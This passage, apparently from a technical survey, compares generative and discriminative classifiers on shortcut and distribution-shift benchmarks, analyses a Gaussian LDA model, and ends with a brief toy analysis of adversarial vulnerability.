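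Jaini and colleagues also tested whether noise could explain the shape bias by training an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test images were noisy too. Noise hides fine texture before it hides outlines, so it may cause much of the shape bias of diffusion classifiers. It can't explain the shape bias of all generative classifiers, because Parti has a shape bias of 92% without any diffusion noise.

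Their full results also include ResNet-50 networks adversarially trained to resist $L_2$ perturbations. Networks trained with a perturbation budget of 3 made mistakes more like people's than those trained with a budget of 0 (error consistency of 0.239 versus 0.178), but they were slightly less accurate on the altered images (53.0% versus 54.5%).

### Five tests with known shortcuts

Li, Kumar and Pathak avoided many of these differences in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* by training every classifier from scratch on the same data. Their five benchmarks contain shortcuts or change the source of the data:

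- Waterbirds shows water birds and land birds, mostly in front of a matching background.
- CelebA asks whether a person is blond, and very few of the blond people in it are men.
- Camelyon contains tissue images from three hospitals, with test images from a fourth.
- FMoW contains satellite images, and the test varies both the region and the year.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of some demographic groups are correlated with the label.

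The image experiments compared a diffusion classifier with ResNets of three sizes. The text experiments compared an autoregressive transformer, which reads the label before the comment, with a transformer that predicts the label directly. The discriminative classifiers also included three methods designed to counter shortcuts. All settings were chosen without information about the shift.

The table gives accuracy on ordinary test data and on shifted data. For Camelyon, the shifted figure is the accuracy at the new hospital. For the other datasets, it is the accuracy on the group with the worst results, such as blond men. The discriminative figures are the best for each column, so they may come from different methods.

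| Benchmark | Ordinary: discriminative | Ordinary: generative | Shifted: discriminative | Shifted: generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8% | 96.8% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 94.1% | 91.2% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 52.1% | 62.8% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

On shifted data, the generative classifier's lead ranges from half a point on CelebA to 46.5 points on Waterbirds. It trails on ordinary data for CelebA and CivilComments. On CivilComments, it scores 3.3 points higher on the worst group but 10.8 points lower overall, which is a poor tradeoff for many uses.

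A larger model or extra data could have produced these gains. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and ResNet-50 has 26 million, but larger ResNets were not consistently better, and the generative text model was smaller than the discriminative model it was compared with. The diffusion classifier also used a pretrained image encoder. When Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced the encoder with a simple linear compression, accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group fell to 61.7%, still nearly twice that of the best discriminative classifier, while accuracy on the shifted Camelyon data rose to 93.8%.

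They attribute the advantage to generative models learning from each training example for longer. Once a shortcut classifies most examples correctly, the usual classification loss on them is close to zero, so the network learns little else from them. A generative model can still learn from these examples because it can always improve its prediction of the input. Gradient sizes during training on CivilComments fit this account.

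A further experiment trained the same transformer with three objectives. Predicting only the label gave 35.7% accuracy on the worst group. Placing the label after the comment, so that the model learned $p(x)$ as well as $p(y\mid x)$, gave 35.4%. Placing it before the comment, so that the model learned $p(x\mid y)$, gave 61.4%. Learning a density alongside a classifier therefore did not help against the shortcut, just as it had not protected HybViT from attacks, and accuracy improved only when the density determined the prediction.

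### When a Gaussian classifier ignores a shortcut

Li, Kumar and Pathak then studied a simple case in which they could vary the data. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability, and the input has three kinds of features:

- The core feature is Gaussian with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- The shortcut equals $yB$ in 90% of examples and $-yB$ in the rest.
- About a thousand noise features carry no information about the label.

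The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits one Gaussian per class with a shared covariance, and the discriminative classifier is logistic regression. With $\sigma=0.15$, the two had similar accuracy on ordinary data, but LDA did much better on the minority of examples in which the shortcut is wrong. LDA gave the shortcut almost no weight after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. With so many noise features, logistic regression can fit a small training set by combining the shortcut with chance patterns in the noise.

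With unlimited data, LDA weights each feature by the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature, this is $2/0.15^2\approx89$. The shortcut's means differ by $1.6B$ and its variance is $0.36B^2$, so its weight is about $4.4/B$, and it raises or lowers the score by about 4.4 whatever the value of $B$. A typical core feature contributes about 89, so a wrong shortcut has little effect on LDA.

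The advantage disappears when the core feature is less reliable. At $\sigma=0.6$, the core feature contributes only 5.6 on average, while the shortcut still contributes 4.4. LDA is then 99.9% accurate when the shortcut is right and 63% accurate on the minority of examples where it is wrong. The optimal rule gives the shortcut a contribution of only $\ln9\approx2.2$ and is 84% accurate on that minority. LDA overweights the shortcut because it models a feature with two possible values as a Gaussian. In the experiments, LDA also did worse than logistic regression at $\sigma=0.6$, on both ordinary and minority data.

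Li, Kumar and Pathak mapped whether logistic regression or LDA, a generative classifier, does better with 32 training examples as the shortcut's scale $B$ and the noise level $\sigma$ vary. Logistic regression does better on both ordinary and minority data when there is little noise, and LDA does better on both when there is a lot. In between, logistic regression does better on ordinary data and LDA on minority data. They place Waterbirds and FMoW in the region where LDA does better on both, CelebA and CivilComments in the mixed region, and Camelyon on the border. But they did so after seeing the results, and nobody knows how to measure $B$ or $\sigma$ for a photograph, so the map can't yet be used to predict which classifier will do better on a new dataset.

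### Shifts on which generative classifiers lose

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* reports a broader comparison with less favourable results. All of its classifiers were trained on ImageNet and tested on 100 classes, or 113 for ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions. ResNet-50 scores low on ImageNet-A because the dataset's creators selected photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

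| Classifier | ImageNet | Sketches | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 34.7% | 2.0% |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9% | 55.2% | 30.4% | 14.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2% | 52.0% | 36.3% | 21.7% |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 16.2% |
| Autoregressive classifier, improved | 89.3% | 34.0% | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Normalizing flow | 51.1% | 14.6% | 4.0% | 3.2% |

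The diffusion classifier does well on sketches, but one of the vision transformers does better. The study attributes the diffusion classifier's strength to denoising, which is consistent with the effect of noise on ResNet-50's shape bias. Denoising doesn't explain the result on CivilComments, where the generative classifier was autoregressive and involved no denoising.

Diffusion classifiers can also depend more on the background than discriminative ones. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 with OpenCLIP, a discriminative model with the same text encoder. On photographs from 20 classes, changing the background's texture lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4% to 72.4% and OpenCLIP's from 97.5% to 90.1%. Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy to 81.3% and OpenCLIP's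 to 97.1%.

Large objects caused a similar problem. In scenes with two to five objects, each classifier had to choose between a correct caption and one with a single wrong object. When the wrong object replaced the largest one, the diffusion classifier was right 95% of the time. When it replaced a smaller one, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 77% for OpenCLIP.

Both failures follow from the decision rule, which adds up the denoising error over the whole image. A large background or object contributes more to the total than a small one, even if it is irrelevant to the question. Irrelevant regions can therefore affect the decision unless the model's error there is the same under every label.

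The diffusion classifier was better than OpenCLIP at linking colours to objects. When shown two fruits in their natural colours and asked for the colour of one, it named the other fruit's colour in 64% of cases, compared with 87% for OpenCLIP. Fathi and colleagues say that it also gave more correct answers in every category, but in their own figures it did worse on materials, with 7.9% correct compared with OpenCLIP's 25.9%.

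### From shifted data to deliberate attacks

An attacker looks for the change to the data that most hurts a particular classifier, whereas a distribution shift does not depend on the classifier. Li, Kumar and Pathak cite earlier evidence that adversarial robustness does not carry over to shifted data, and the results for adversarially trained ResNets in Jaini and colleagues' comparison are consistent with it.

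The reverse inference also fails in the Gaussian example. With $\sigma=0.15$ again and a very faint shortcut, $B=0.01$, LDA still classifies nearly all minority examples correctly, because a wrong shortcut subtracts only 4.4 from a score of about 89. But the shortcut's weight is now $4.4/0.01\approx444$, and an attacker can move the feature beyond $\pm0.01$. For a typical input, a total shift of about 0.21, almost all of it in the shortcut, reaches the decision boundary, whereas a classifier that used only the core feature would require a shift of 1.

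LDA thus passes the shortcut test almost perfectly but is about five times easier to attack than necessary. Its density would expose this attack because the altered shortcut lies more than 30 standard deviations from its class mean.
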